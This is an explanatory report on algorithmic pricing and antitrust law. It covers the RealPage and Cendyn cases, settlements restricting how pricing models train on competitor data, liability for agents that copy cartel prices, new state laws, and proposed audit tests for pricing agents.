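According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, a large apartment manager, landlords sent RealPage confidential data every day, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, and estimates of current and future occupancy. RealPage drew this data from the programs landlords use to collect rent and manage leases, including one made by its competitor Yardi. RealPage's pricing software used each landlord's data to help produce recommendations for that landlord's competitors.

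The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for RealPage describes three of the models behind these recommendations. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment. The other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one after. All three predict what tenants will do, so they are not behaviour cloning of landlords' rents.

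However, another part of the software used rivals' rents as a reference. For each type of apartment in a building, a chart showed a minimum and a maximum market rent, calculated from prices at other properties. In the judgment, these are called the pricing floor and ceiling. This range is the closest thing in the court records to an imitation prior, although it sets limits on recommendations instead of penalizing them for departing from observed prices.

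### From the first lawsuit to the settlements

Renters filed the first suit in October 2022, according to *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026). More suits soon followed against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The landlords argued that they had only signed separate licences with RealPage and had no agreement with each other.

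In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee refused to dismiss the renters' claims. In a passage Kully and Kadoura quote, the court said the most persuasive evidence of an agreement was that each landlord supplied its own data "knowing that RealPage would require the same from its horizontal competitors". A court in Washington State reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about landlords that used Yardi's pricing software.

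The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The department claimed that the landlords violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by sharing confidential information through RealPage, and separately by each agreeing with RealPage to use its software in a way that aligned their prices with competitors'. For the second claim, it alleged that the landlords understood that using the software would probably have this effect. It did not need to show that they had promised each other to charge a particular rent.

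Five of the landlords have since settled with the Justice Department. Cortland settled in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December, according to the department's page of case documents, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. Willow Bridge followed in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, and LivCor also each agreed to pay $7 million to nine states.

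RealPage itself settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). MLex described the approval as final in its headline, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), but as preliminary in its summary. WSOC-TV, a North Carolina broadcaster, reported that the judge had approved the final judgment.

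Some states and the District of Columbia are still suing RealPage. The company argued that its federal settlement made the states' claims moot, but Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument. The District's lawsuit is separate, and a judge cancelled its March 2027 jury trial date.

### What RealPage may learn from

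The federal judgment sets different rules for training a model and for using it to recommend rents. When recommending a rent, the software may no longer use confidential data from properties with a different owner, even if the data are old. A narrow exception covers buildings without enough history of their own. RealPage had 180 days to comply with the judgment's main data rules.

RealPage may train its models on other owners' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in effect. A rent agreed 18 months ago under a two-year lease would therefore normally be excluded. But if RealPage trains on a database copy that was at least 16 months old when the model went into use, the leases in it do not count as still in effect.

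The judgment also restricts what RealPage can do with old data. The company may use other owners' confidential rents only to train the model that predicts whether tenants will renew after an offer, not to calculate a market rent. Models trained on other owners' confidential data also may not identify geographic effects more local than a state.

The 12-month rule makes it harder to enforce a collusive price, because last year's rents do not reveal a price cut made last week.

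However, the rule would not stop a model from learning a collusive price, and could even make the problem worse. In the earlier example of a hotel with five years of rates, where only the last year was competitive, the agent priced high about 71% of the time. If its developers could use only data at least 12 months old, they would have to leave out the competitive year. Every remaining price would be high, so the agent would always price high.

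The limit on how RealPage may use confidential rents mostly prevents this. The renewal model predicts tenants' decisions and does not reproduce landlords' rents. But if all the landlords in an area raised rents together, many tenants may have renewed because they had nowhere cheaper to go. A model trained on those renewals could still overestimate how many tenants would accept an increase from one landlord acting alone.

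The exception for buildings with little history is closer to the case of the new hotel. RealPage may use another owner's confidential data for such a building until the building has two years of its own, but only if its owner has no comparable building. The data must come from outside the building's metropolitan area, and RealPage may not give the same data to different owners within that area.

Under an equivalent rule, a new hotel would learn from hotels in another town. It would not copy its own town's inflated rates, and two new hotels would not start from the same record. This seems a better safeguard against copied local prices than a minimum age.

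### Price floors, overrides and outside checks

The judgment also requires the software's percentage limits on day-to-day changes in recommendations to be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the pricing floor as they can rise above the ceiling. RealPage may not discourage landlords from overriding a recommendation or reward them for accepting one.

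These rules remove some reasons for rents to rise more easily than they fall. Rivals' prices can still influence rents, though, because the judgment doesn't prevent RealPage from calculating a range from public asking rents. Even if landlords are free to go below that range, they might rarely do so.

A court-appointed monitor will normally serve for three years and may inspect the code and documents that show how RealPage trains its models. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. Researchers are unlikely to learn much from the monitor, because the monitor's reports to the government are confidential outside legal proceedings.

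In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, questioned how the settlement would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. It also asked why RealPage could still use data that a landlord enters about another owner's property.

The second question concerns a real gap in the settlement. RealPage may not train on competitor data that a landlord enters or pass them to other landlords, but the ban on using confidential data for recommendations does not cover them. A landlord that learned a rival's rents by phone could apparently enter them and receive a recommendation that took them into account. The government replied that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

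The landlords' settlements close some of this gap for the companies that signed them. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge bars the company from soliciting other landlords' confidential data to set rents, whether by telephone, by survey or at industry meetings. It also bars the company from training its own pricing software on outside confidential data of any age. But the company may use outside products that meet the weaker RealPage terms, including products trained on year-old confidential data.

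### The renters' $359.925 million

In separate settlements of the renters' class action in Tennessee, landlords agreed to create a $359,925,000 fund and change some business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The list of about 40 settling defendants does not include RealPage. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025.

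*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval to the settlement terms, according to a court filing of October 15, 2026. The court found the terms fair and adequate for the renters and dismissed their claims against the settling companies.

The landlords deny wrongdoing, and according to the settlement website the court has not decided who is right, so the approval does not mean that they fixed rents. The fund is roughly a quarter of the $1.3 billion that Calder-Wang and Kim's figures imply for a single year, but its size is not an estimate of overcharges, because a defendant might pay that much out of fear of losing or to avoid an expensive trial. The settlements also ended these claims before a trial could test the evidence about the software in public.

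### Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn

The hotel cases concern Rainmaker, a group of pricing programs that Cendyn bought in 2019. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests sued Cendyn and hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. They first claimed that the hotels had conspired with each other to charge the rates the software recommended. A federal court in Nevada dismissed that claim, partly because the guests had not alleged that the hotels shared confidential information by using the software.

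The guests then argued that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together harmed competition, but the court dismissed that claim too. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) reports that the guests appealed both dismissals. They dropped the conspiracy claim during the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nevada, considered only the claim about the licences.

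On August 15, 2025, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal. It concluded that the licences did not restrain any hotel's pricing because they did not require hotels to follow Cendyn's recommendations. Each hotel gave Cendyn its own confidential data, but the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the court as saying that the guests did not allege that Cendyn "pools, shares, or uses" one hotel's data in another's recommendations.

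The court left open the possibility that its analysis "might change" if plaintiffs alleged that Cendyn shared hotels' confidential information among its customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), another law firm's comparison of the cases. In a footnote, the court also noted that competing hotels could have agreed to follow the recommendations. But such an agreement would be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the claim the guests had dropped.

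The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on December 11, 2025, according to Law360's page tracking the appeal, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026.

### Atlantic City hotels and Cendyn

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests made similar claims about Atlantic City hotels but kept the conspiracy claim on appeal. They alleged that Rainmaker continuously combined confidential price and occupancy data from competing hotels, recommended room rates several times a day, and automatically loaded those rates into the hotels' systems.

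The hotels could override the recommendations, but the guests alleged that Cendyn told the hotels to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it overrode the software. The guests also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024. The judge noted that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years and kept the final say over their prices. He found no clear allegation that Cendyn pooled their data, and concluded that the alleged conspiracy lacked an agreement among the hotels themselves.

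The Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026. It gave more weight to how the hotels used the software during the alleged conspiracy, which began by 2018, than to when each hotel had bought it. The hotels' right to override recommendations was not a complete defence, because sellers can agree on a price and still sometimes depart from it. The court added that the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely charged prices other than those recommended.

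The court also considered room rates. Atlantic City hotels had traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers, but between 2017 and 2019, occupancy reportedly fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. The court reasoned that with more rooms empty, at least some hotels should have cut their rates to bring in guests who would also gamble. It could think of no explanation besides collusion for the hotels' confidence that rivals would not undercut them.

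That seems too strong. The court's own figures show that gambling fell from 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Hotels that came to depend less on gambling would have had less reason to discount rooms. These figures aren't conclusive, because higher room rates would also increase the rooms' share of revenue. Hard Rock also doesn't fit the alleged pattern. It opened in 2018 and used the same software, but its rates showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

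The software's training could also explain why some hotels fail to cut their rates. An agent trained with a large penalty for departing from past rates may keep them high even when a discount would be more profitable. Such a penalty could explain why rates stayed high as rooms emptied, but not why they rose. No one alleged that Rainmaker had such a penalty, and the court stressed that it was not drawing any conclusions about how the software works.

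The alleged 90% acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since hotels would follow good independent advice as readily as collusive advice. In Cao and Hu's example of a shared model, a 90% rate would be enough to sustain high prices only if the vendor compared high and low recommendations without accounting for rivals' prices. Only evidence about how Rainmaker learned could show whether it made the comparison this way.

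### Whether the two rulings conflict

The two appellate rulings are largely compatible, although one group of guests lost and the other won. The Ninth Circuit decided whether separate licences restrained competition, while the Third Circuit decided whether hotels had plausibly agreed with each other. Arnold & Porter also conclude that the outcomes differed mainly because the plaintiffs' theories and allegations differed. A claim like the one in Atlantic City could still succeed in the Ninth Circuit if plaintiffs clearly alleged pooled data and an agreement to follow the recommendations.

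The rulings also have good reason to treat the right to override recommendations differently. That right matters a great deal when the only question is what a licence requires, but less when the question is whether competitors have an understanding that they will follow the software voluntarily.

The Third Circuit and the trial courts disagree more sharply. The New Jersey judge had relied on the Nevada court's dismissal of the conspiracy claim in *Gibson*. According to Kully and Kadoura, the judge wrote that the Atlantic City guests went to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply, without ever clearly saying, that Cendyn pooled hotels' data. The Third Circuit read the same complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's data along with its competitors'.

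Kully and Kadoura think the Third Circuit's general suspicion of pricing algorithms made it more generous to the guests, and that future plaintiffs may find it easier to get past this first stage. They still see a consensus that plaintiffs must allege pooled confidential data. The Third Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, where the Atlantic City guests will have to support their claims with evidence. If the evidence shows that Rainmaker calculated each hotel's rates separately, the guests will lose much of what distinguished their case from *Gibson*.

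### Copying prices that anyone can see

None of these courts found it unlawful to copy competitors' public prices, but they did not have to decide that question. The cases concern shared confidential data and a vendor's recommendations. The Third Circuit mentions competitors' public prices as an ordinary input to pricing software and says that using algorithms to compete is not wrong in itself.

The RealPage judgment likewise does not restrict the use of public data, including asking rents and special offers on websites and anything a landlord would tell a genuine prospective renter. Under the Willow Bridge judgment, charging a subscription for data does not by itself make them confidential.

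If several hotels separately trained agents on rates from a booking site and penalized the agents for departing from those rates, some of the usual signs of an agreement could appear even though the hotels never made one.

| Sign of an agreement | Would it appear? |
|---|---|
| Prices move together | Probably, because the agents learned the same patterns |
| Hotels don't make profitable price cuts | Yes, if the training penalty is large enough |
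| Hotels have a motive to keep prices high | Yes, as they would in most markets |
| Rivals' confidential data influence prices | No |
| Competitors follow the same vendor's advice | No |
| Hotels exchange assurances or adopt a common plan | No |

Courts therefore can't use the first three signs to distinguish copied prices from an agreement. They have good reason to give more weight to pooled data and a shared understanding, which would be absent here. But as a result, hotels could keep charging an old cartel's prices without giving guests the evidence they need for a Section 1 claim.

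At least two of the landlords' settlements go a little further. According to the Justice Department's statement, Pinnacle may not use an outside product that has rent floors based on competing properties' prices, or that uses those prices to limit how far recommendations can fall. The statement does not restrict this ban to confidential prices. The Willow Bridge judgment bars outside products with any rent floor or limit on decreases, unless the company or the building's owner chooses that floor or limit manually and without other owners' confidential data. Both restrictions therefore seem to cover a floor that software calculates from public rents, which could keep rents up in much the same way as an imitation prior. But Willow Bridge can avoid its restriction by using a product that meets the RealPage terms, and neither settlement establishes that such floors are illegal for other companies.

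## Who is legally responsible when an agent copies a collusive price

A guest who pays an old cartel's rate at a new hotel could blame the hotel, the company that built its pricing agent, or the former cartel members whose rates the agent copied. Under American and European law, liability depends less on how high the rate is than on where the hotel got its data and what the people involved knew. No court appears to have decided a case about an imitation prior, so some of the answers here are inferences from older rules.

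The agent itself cannot be liable. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp describes pricing programs as tools rather than market participants. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly treat an algorithm like an employee or consultant working under the firm's control. A firm therefore can't escape liability by pointing out that software chose its prices. But it is liable only for conduct that breaks the law, and copying a price may be legal.

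### Concerted practices in European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between firms. It also bans concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. In a 1975 case about sugar producers, the EU's Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but may not use direct or indirect contact to influence a competitor or reveal their own plans. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Hotels that had separately trained their pricing agents on the same public rates would have that training as another explanation.

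The leading case on shared software concerns E-TURAS, a Lithuanian booking system that many travel agencies used on their websites. According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the system's administrator messaged agencies in August 2009 that it would cap online discounts at 3%. It then changed the software to reduce larger discounts to 3% automatically. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies and the platform's owner, Eturas, had broken the law, although Eturas did not compete with the agencies.

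Some agencies replied that they had never read the message. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a court may presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if the agency knew of the message. The agency can rebut that presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself, reported the practice or systematically gave larger discounts. A firm can therefore join a concerted practice in the EU by knowingly going along with a change to shared software. American plaintiffs could also use a firm's failure to object as evidence, but they would still have to show that the sellers had committed to a common scheme.

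Two other rulings help determine when vendors and their clients are liable. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for a cartel of companies making heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. In 2015 the court upheld its fines even though it sold no stabilisers. Under that ruling, a facilitator is liable if it means to contribute to the cartel's aims and either knows what the members are doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a Latvian case, a contractor had used one client's bid to prepare bids for that client's competitors. The court held that a client is liable for an independent contractor's collusion only if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

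### Four sources of copied prices

The table covers cases where the copied prices did not come from a cartel. "Settled" means that established law gives the answer, and "inference" means that courts would have to extend that law.

| What the hotel's agent copies | The hotel | The vendor or model developer | The sellers whose prices it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel's own past prices | Not liable (settled) | Probably not liable (inference) | No other seller involved |
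| Rivals' public prices | Not liable if it acts alone (settled) | Probably not liable without a common plan (inference) | Not liable for posting prices independently (settled) |
| Confidential data that a vendor pools | Liable if it knowingly joins a plan to coordinate prices (settled, but courts differ on proof) | Liable if it knowingly organises the plan (settled, with the same difficulty) | Liable if they knowingly join the plan (settled, with the same difficulty) |
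| Habits of a general-purpose model that rivals also use | Probably not liable (inference) | Probably not liable (inference) | Probably not liable (inference) |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 both require at least two independent parties, and a hotel that copies its own past prices is acting alone. American law does not generally prohibit a single firm from charging a high price. EU law prohibits unfair prices by a dominant firm, but a hotel with several competitors is rarely dominant. A vendor that trains each client's agent only on that client's records is in much the same legal position as Cendyn was for the claims the Ninth Circuit considered in *Gibson*.

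Copying rivals' public prices is also lawful if the hotel decides to do it alone, even if every other hotel in town makes the same decision. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but a 1984 appeals court decision, *Ethyl*, limits that power. The commission had challenged pricing practices that several makers of petrol additives had adopted separately. The court required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of an independent business reason. A new hotel with no booking history has an obvious business reason to learn from other hotels' rates.

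However, a shared pricing plan can be illegal even if it uses only public data. Suppose a vendor tells every hotel in town that its next update will keep all their agents close to current rates. Under the *Eturas* ruling, a European court could presume that a hotel that knew of the announcement and kept using the software had joined a concerted practice. The vendor might be liable as a facilitator, as AC-Treuhand was.

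Hovenkamp distinguishes exchanging information from fixing prices when a vendor pools confidential data. If sellers give a vendor their prices and sales and receive combined figures in return, they have agreed to exchange information, which is often lawful. If each seller also commits to charging what the vendor recommends, they have formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy to fix prices. He considers RealPage a case of price-fixing because, as he reads it, landlords agreed to charge the recommended rents. But the ruling he quotes assumed the renters' claims were true.

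If a new hotel does not know that its vendor's model learned from competitors' confidential data, American plaintiffs would struggle to show that the hotel had joined a common scheme. Under *VM Remonts*, the hotel could still be liable in the EU if it accepted a risk of collusion that it should have foreseen. It would find it hard to claim ignorance if the vendor had advertised its access to competitors' bookings, but would have a much better defence if the vendor had hidden the source of its data.

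The law is least certain for rivals that separately use the same general-purpose model. In the models of Chica and colleagues and of Cao and Hu, sellers can charge high prices without agreeing to do so. The developer of a general chatbot may not know which customers compete, so it would probably not meet the test for a facilitator. That could change if the developer marketed the model to competing hotels as a way to avoid discounting.

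Similar prompts are not much evidence of an agreement either, because many firms would independently ask a model to maximise profit efficiently. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, simulated two firms that used Google's Gemini to decide how much of two products to make. When the prompts emphasised efficiency, each firm came to dominate one product after two rounds, but when the prompts were about undercutting and dominating the rival, the firms had only partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran want regulators to say when similar prompts create a legal risk. But they report no prices or competitive benchmark, so their results don't show that the split harmed customers.

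### When the copied prices came from a cartel

If the copied rates came from a real cartel, its members are liable for the cartel whatever anyone later does with their prices. The copying hotel does not join the cartel just by charging the same rate, even if it suspects where the rate came from. It would have to do something more, such as assuring the members that it will not undercut them. The vendor would face more legal risk if it knew about the cartel and sold a copy of the cartel's prices to help the members keep rates up after they stopped meeting. That resembles AC-Treuhand's role, although no court has applied the ruling to training data.

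A former cartel member might also train an agent on its own past prices. In *EMI Records v CBS* (1976), the Court of Justice held that Article 101 can cover the continuing effects of an agreement that has formally ended, but only if the firms' behaviour still suggests coordination. One hotel training on its old records probably would not be enough. If all the former members kept the same cartel-era records for training, a court might suspect that they had planned it together.

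Guests of an innocent copier may still be able to claim compensation from the cartel. Economists use the term "umbrella pricing" for when a seller outside a cartel charges more because the cartel has raised prices across the market. The main European ruling on this is *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A subsidiary of the Austrian railways had bought lifts and escalators from companies outside a cartel. It sought about €1.84 million from the cartel's members, claiming that the cartel had enabled those companies to charge more.

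Austrian law ruled out buyers' claims against a cartel over prices charged by outsiders, because the outsiders had set those prices themselves. The court held that national law may not exclude such claims automatically, since an outsider can set its price independently but still do so "by reference to a market price distorted by that cartel". A buyer must still show that the cartel was liable to raise outsiders' prices in that market, and that its members could not ignore this.

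American courts disagree about whether customers of firms outside a cartel can recover damages from its members. In *Mid-West Paper Products v. Continental Group* (1979), the Third Circuit refused to let such customers recover from the alleged conspirators, partly because the damages would be too speculative. The Seventh Circuit reasoned in *U.S. Gypsum v. Indiana Gas* (2003) that a cartel raises prices throughout a market, so outsiders' customers suffer the same kind of injury as the cartel's own. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. The Third Circuit covers Atlantic City, so a guest there who paid a cartel's rate at a hotel that copied it without joining the conspiracy might have no federal claim for damages against anyone.

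Copying also makes it harder to decide how much the cartel should pay. In the earlier example of two hotels, the competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. Suppose one hotel represents a cartel that charges 6 and the other is an outsider. If the outsider maximised its own profit, it would charge 4.5 and sell 9 rooms, so its guests would overpay by 4.5 in total. If it copied the cartel, it would charge 6 and sell 6 rooms, and its guests would overpay by 12. The cartel's members could argue that they should pay only 4.5, because the rest came from the outsider's choice of software.

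*Kone* does not settle that argument, but its description of a price set by reference to a distorted market fits a copied price at least as well as it fits an outsider's best response. The cartel members' stronger defence may be that they could not have foreseen the copying. This defence will weaken as training software on competitors' rates becomes common among sellers.

The lift buyer claimed that it bought while the cartel was raising prices, but an imitation prior can keep a hotel's rates high for years after a cartel ends. A guest who paid those later rates would also have to show that the cartel still caused the overcharge, and the former members would blame the hotel for failing to update its data. If a European court accepted the guest's claim, the former members could owe damages for prices they no longer charged or benefited from.

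### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main provisions, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, are part of the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. They prohibit using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" either as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". The data does not have to be confidential.

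The definition could therefore cover a vendor's agent that copied public rates, if at least two hotels used it. It would probably not cover an agent that one hotel built for itself. Even when the definition covers an agent, using that agent is lawful unless there is also a conspiracy or coercion.

An earlier draft from the California Legislature (2025) would have banned any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data", whether or not anyone had conspired. Even that ban would not have applied to a hotel that copied public rates. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) reports that legislators dropped the ban and suggests they were wary of discouraging innovation.

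The larger change may be to what plaintiffs must allege. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but does not have to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. Hotels with parallel prices could normally argue early in a case that they had an innocent explanation, such as having separately copied the same rates. In California, that explanation might not help them until later in the case. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and created civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

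An early test is a proposed class action filed in June 2026 over Kalibrate, a program that recommends fuel prices. ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) reports that drivers are suing station operators, including Marathon and Circle K, under California's antitrust law. The drivers claim that stations give Kalibrate confidential cost and sales data, and that the program discourages them from undercutting competitors by warning of a "downward spiral". They also say it has a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all stations in an area raise prices together. These are only allegations, but they describe a common plan, and copying a price would not by itself amount to one.

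New York's law covers only residential rents, but it comes closer to regulating an imitation prior. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, software performs a "coordinating function" if it does all of the following:

- collects past or current rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separately owned or managed landlords
- analyses the information, which can include using it "to train an algorithm"
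- recommends rents or other lease terms to a landlord

The law prohibits anyone from knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing software that recommends rents. A separate provision treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if it knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations, so plaintiffs would not have to prove that landlords agreed with each other. Because the law covers past rents and does not mention confidentiality, this provision might apply to a landlord whose software had learned from competitors' advertised rents. But a court could read it more narrowly, because information collected "from" landlords may mean only information they supplied.

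The landlord provision is currently blocked. RealPage sued New York's attorney general in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech (Foley & Lardner, *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules*, 2025). Judge Valerie Caproni granted a preliminary injunction on September 29, 2026. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, so the state must show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal (Devlin, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, 2026). She called the decision a "close call" and, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

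The attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The injunction does not cover the provision on facilitating agreements between landlords.

Other prominent state pricing laws from 2026 address sellers charging individual customers different prices based on their personal data. New Jersey banned this practice in July (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June, after Maryland and Connecticut did (Godoy, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, 2026). The New York bill would also require companies to disclose when an algorithm automatically changes their prices. A hotel that charged every guest the same copied cartel rate would not violate a ban on personalised prices.

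### Whether the law should reach further

Hovenkamp thinks existing law on agreements can deal with shared pricing tools. The Sherman Act requires an agreement but doesn't specify who must make it, so separate agreements between a vendor and each seller can be enough. He therefore considers the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gibson* wrong and says California's new law would have produced a different result. It is doubtful that the law's coercion provision would have done so, because the hotels were free to reject the recommendations. Its easier pleading rule might have helped the guests more. Hovenkamp's approach makes liability depend on what people agreed to do, so it would not cover a hotel that copied public rates on its own.

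Harrington would ban certain pricing algorithms even if their users never agreed to collude. A court can look for a plan to punish price cuts by reading an algorithm's code, or by feeding the algorithm data and observing the prices it sets, whereas it can't inspect a manager's mind. Harrington proposes deciding what to ban by simulating markets in which learning agents sometimes collude and sometimes compete. Researchers would look for features that appear only in the collusive algorithms, then check whether banning those features lowers prices.

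One objection to banning strategies of reward and punishment is that sellers could become afraid to respond to discounts, since matching a rival's price cut can be either punishment or competition. The ban also works poorly for agents with imitation priors. It would miss an agent that always charges an old cartel's price, because that agent doesn't reward or punish anyone. An agent could also violate the ban because it learned from ordinary market data that hotels' rates tend to fall together.

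Another proposal is for a public authority to certify pricing agents before they enter a market. The authority could examine an agent's training data and the penalty for departing from that data, without proving an agreement. Jain and Kiran suggest a milder version in which firms disclose their prompts and test their agents in simulations before using them. But an agent that keeps learning may change after it passes, and one that competes in a test may not compete against different rivals. Certification would also cost small entrants proportionally more. In the United States, a certification rule might face the same free-speech challenge as New York's law if it restricted what vendors could recommend.

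The main objection to wider liability is that responding to rivals' prices is ordinary competition. A hotel has to know what others charge to undercut them, and if the law made that risky, customers could lose discounts. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in the 1960s that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets prices, and that judges are badly placed to set prices themselves. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied that sellers who knowingly keep prices high together have in effect made a tacit agreement, which the law should punish.

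Turner's objection has less force against an imitation prior, because the penalty for departing from past prices is a separate part of the training. A court could order a hotel to remove the penalty, or to leave the cartel years out of the data, without telling the hotel what to charge or stopping it from watching and responding to its rivals. But this remedy would be justified only if the penalty were keeping the price high. An order to retrain every agent that learned from competitors would burden many hotels whose rates had always been competitive.

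## Tests that show whether a prior is holding prices up

Before ordering a hotel to drop its training penalty, a court would need evidence that the penalty was keeping the rate high, which posted rates can't provide. An auditor would need a copy of the pricing agent, its training data, and enough cost and sales records to build a simulator in which rival agents can also learn. Five tests could then distinguish anchored, self-enforcing and start-dependent prices.

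### Start with the competitive price

The auditor should estimate costs and demand, and calculate the competitive price, before anyone chooses the training data. In the earlier example of two hotels with no costs, the competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. If each room cost 3, the competitive price would be 6. The auditor therefore can't tell whether a posted price of 6 is competitive without knowing the costs. The calculation must also allow for limited rooms, which can raise the competitive price.

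Mistakes about demand can hide an overcharge. An auditor who, like the sellers in one earlier simulation, overlooked that rivals' prices move together would calculate a competitive price of 2.08 instead of 1.56 and approve the fully collusive price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that make this mistake, partly using Calder-Wang and Kim's model of rental demand. The safest data come from price changes that rivals did not match, such as one hotel's random experiments.

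### Vary the penalty, then remove it

For the second test, the auditor trains agents at several values of the penalty strength β and plots the average price at each. If the prior is holding prices up, the average price falls towards the competitive level as β falls, as it did in the two-price market.

The test values of β need to be far apart and include some very small ones. Zhu and Chang measured how closely their two hotels' pricing matched by adding up the differences between how often each one charged each price. The total is 0 if the hotels' pricing is identical and 2 if they have no prices in common. It was 0.116 at β = 0, 0.026 at β = 1 and 0.021 at β = 30. Someone who tried only 1 and 30 would see little change and might conclude that the penalty hardly mattered.

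Poor learning can also distort the plot, as it did for Zhu and Chang's revenue-only agents. At β = 0, the auditor should calculate the most profitable response to the rivals' prices and check that the agent comes close to it.

The third test starts with agents that have already trained under the penalty. The auditor sets β to zero and lets all of them keep learning, with enough random exploration to try lower prices. If these agents keep their prices high, but agents trained from scratch at β = 0 price low, the starting policy affects the prices they settle on.

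The first few rounds are a poor guide to whether a prior is holding prices up. Luo and colleagues found that two separately pretrained agents can earn less than the competitive profit when first paired, before they adapt. A sudden fall in prices may only mean that the agents' policies are poorly matched.

### Insert a seller that undercuts

If the price stays high without the penalty, the auditor needs to know whether undercutting would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the usual test, a forced one-round price cut, on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents, and the rival cut its price in 1,013 of them. But the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs when they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. Because the rival usually cut its price after both changes, its cuts are doubtful evidence that the agents are punishing cheating.

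The later return to high prices is also weak evidence. In 914 of the pairs, every possible combination of last-round prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned there after any disturbance.

An auditor should force price increases as well as cuts, and add a seller that keeps undercutting. Grondin and colleagues ran a similar test by permanently holding one agent's price just above the competitive level. The auditor should also calculate the profit from the best undercutting plan over many rounds, because a price is self-enforcing only if no such plan raises profit. A one-round cut lost money in 92% of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, even though the best plan usually raised profit.

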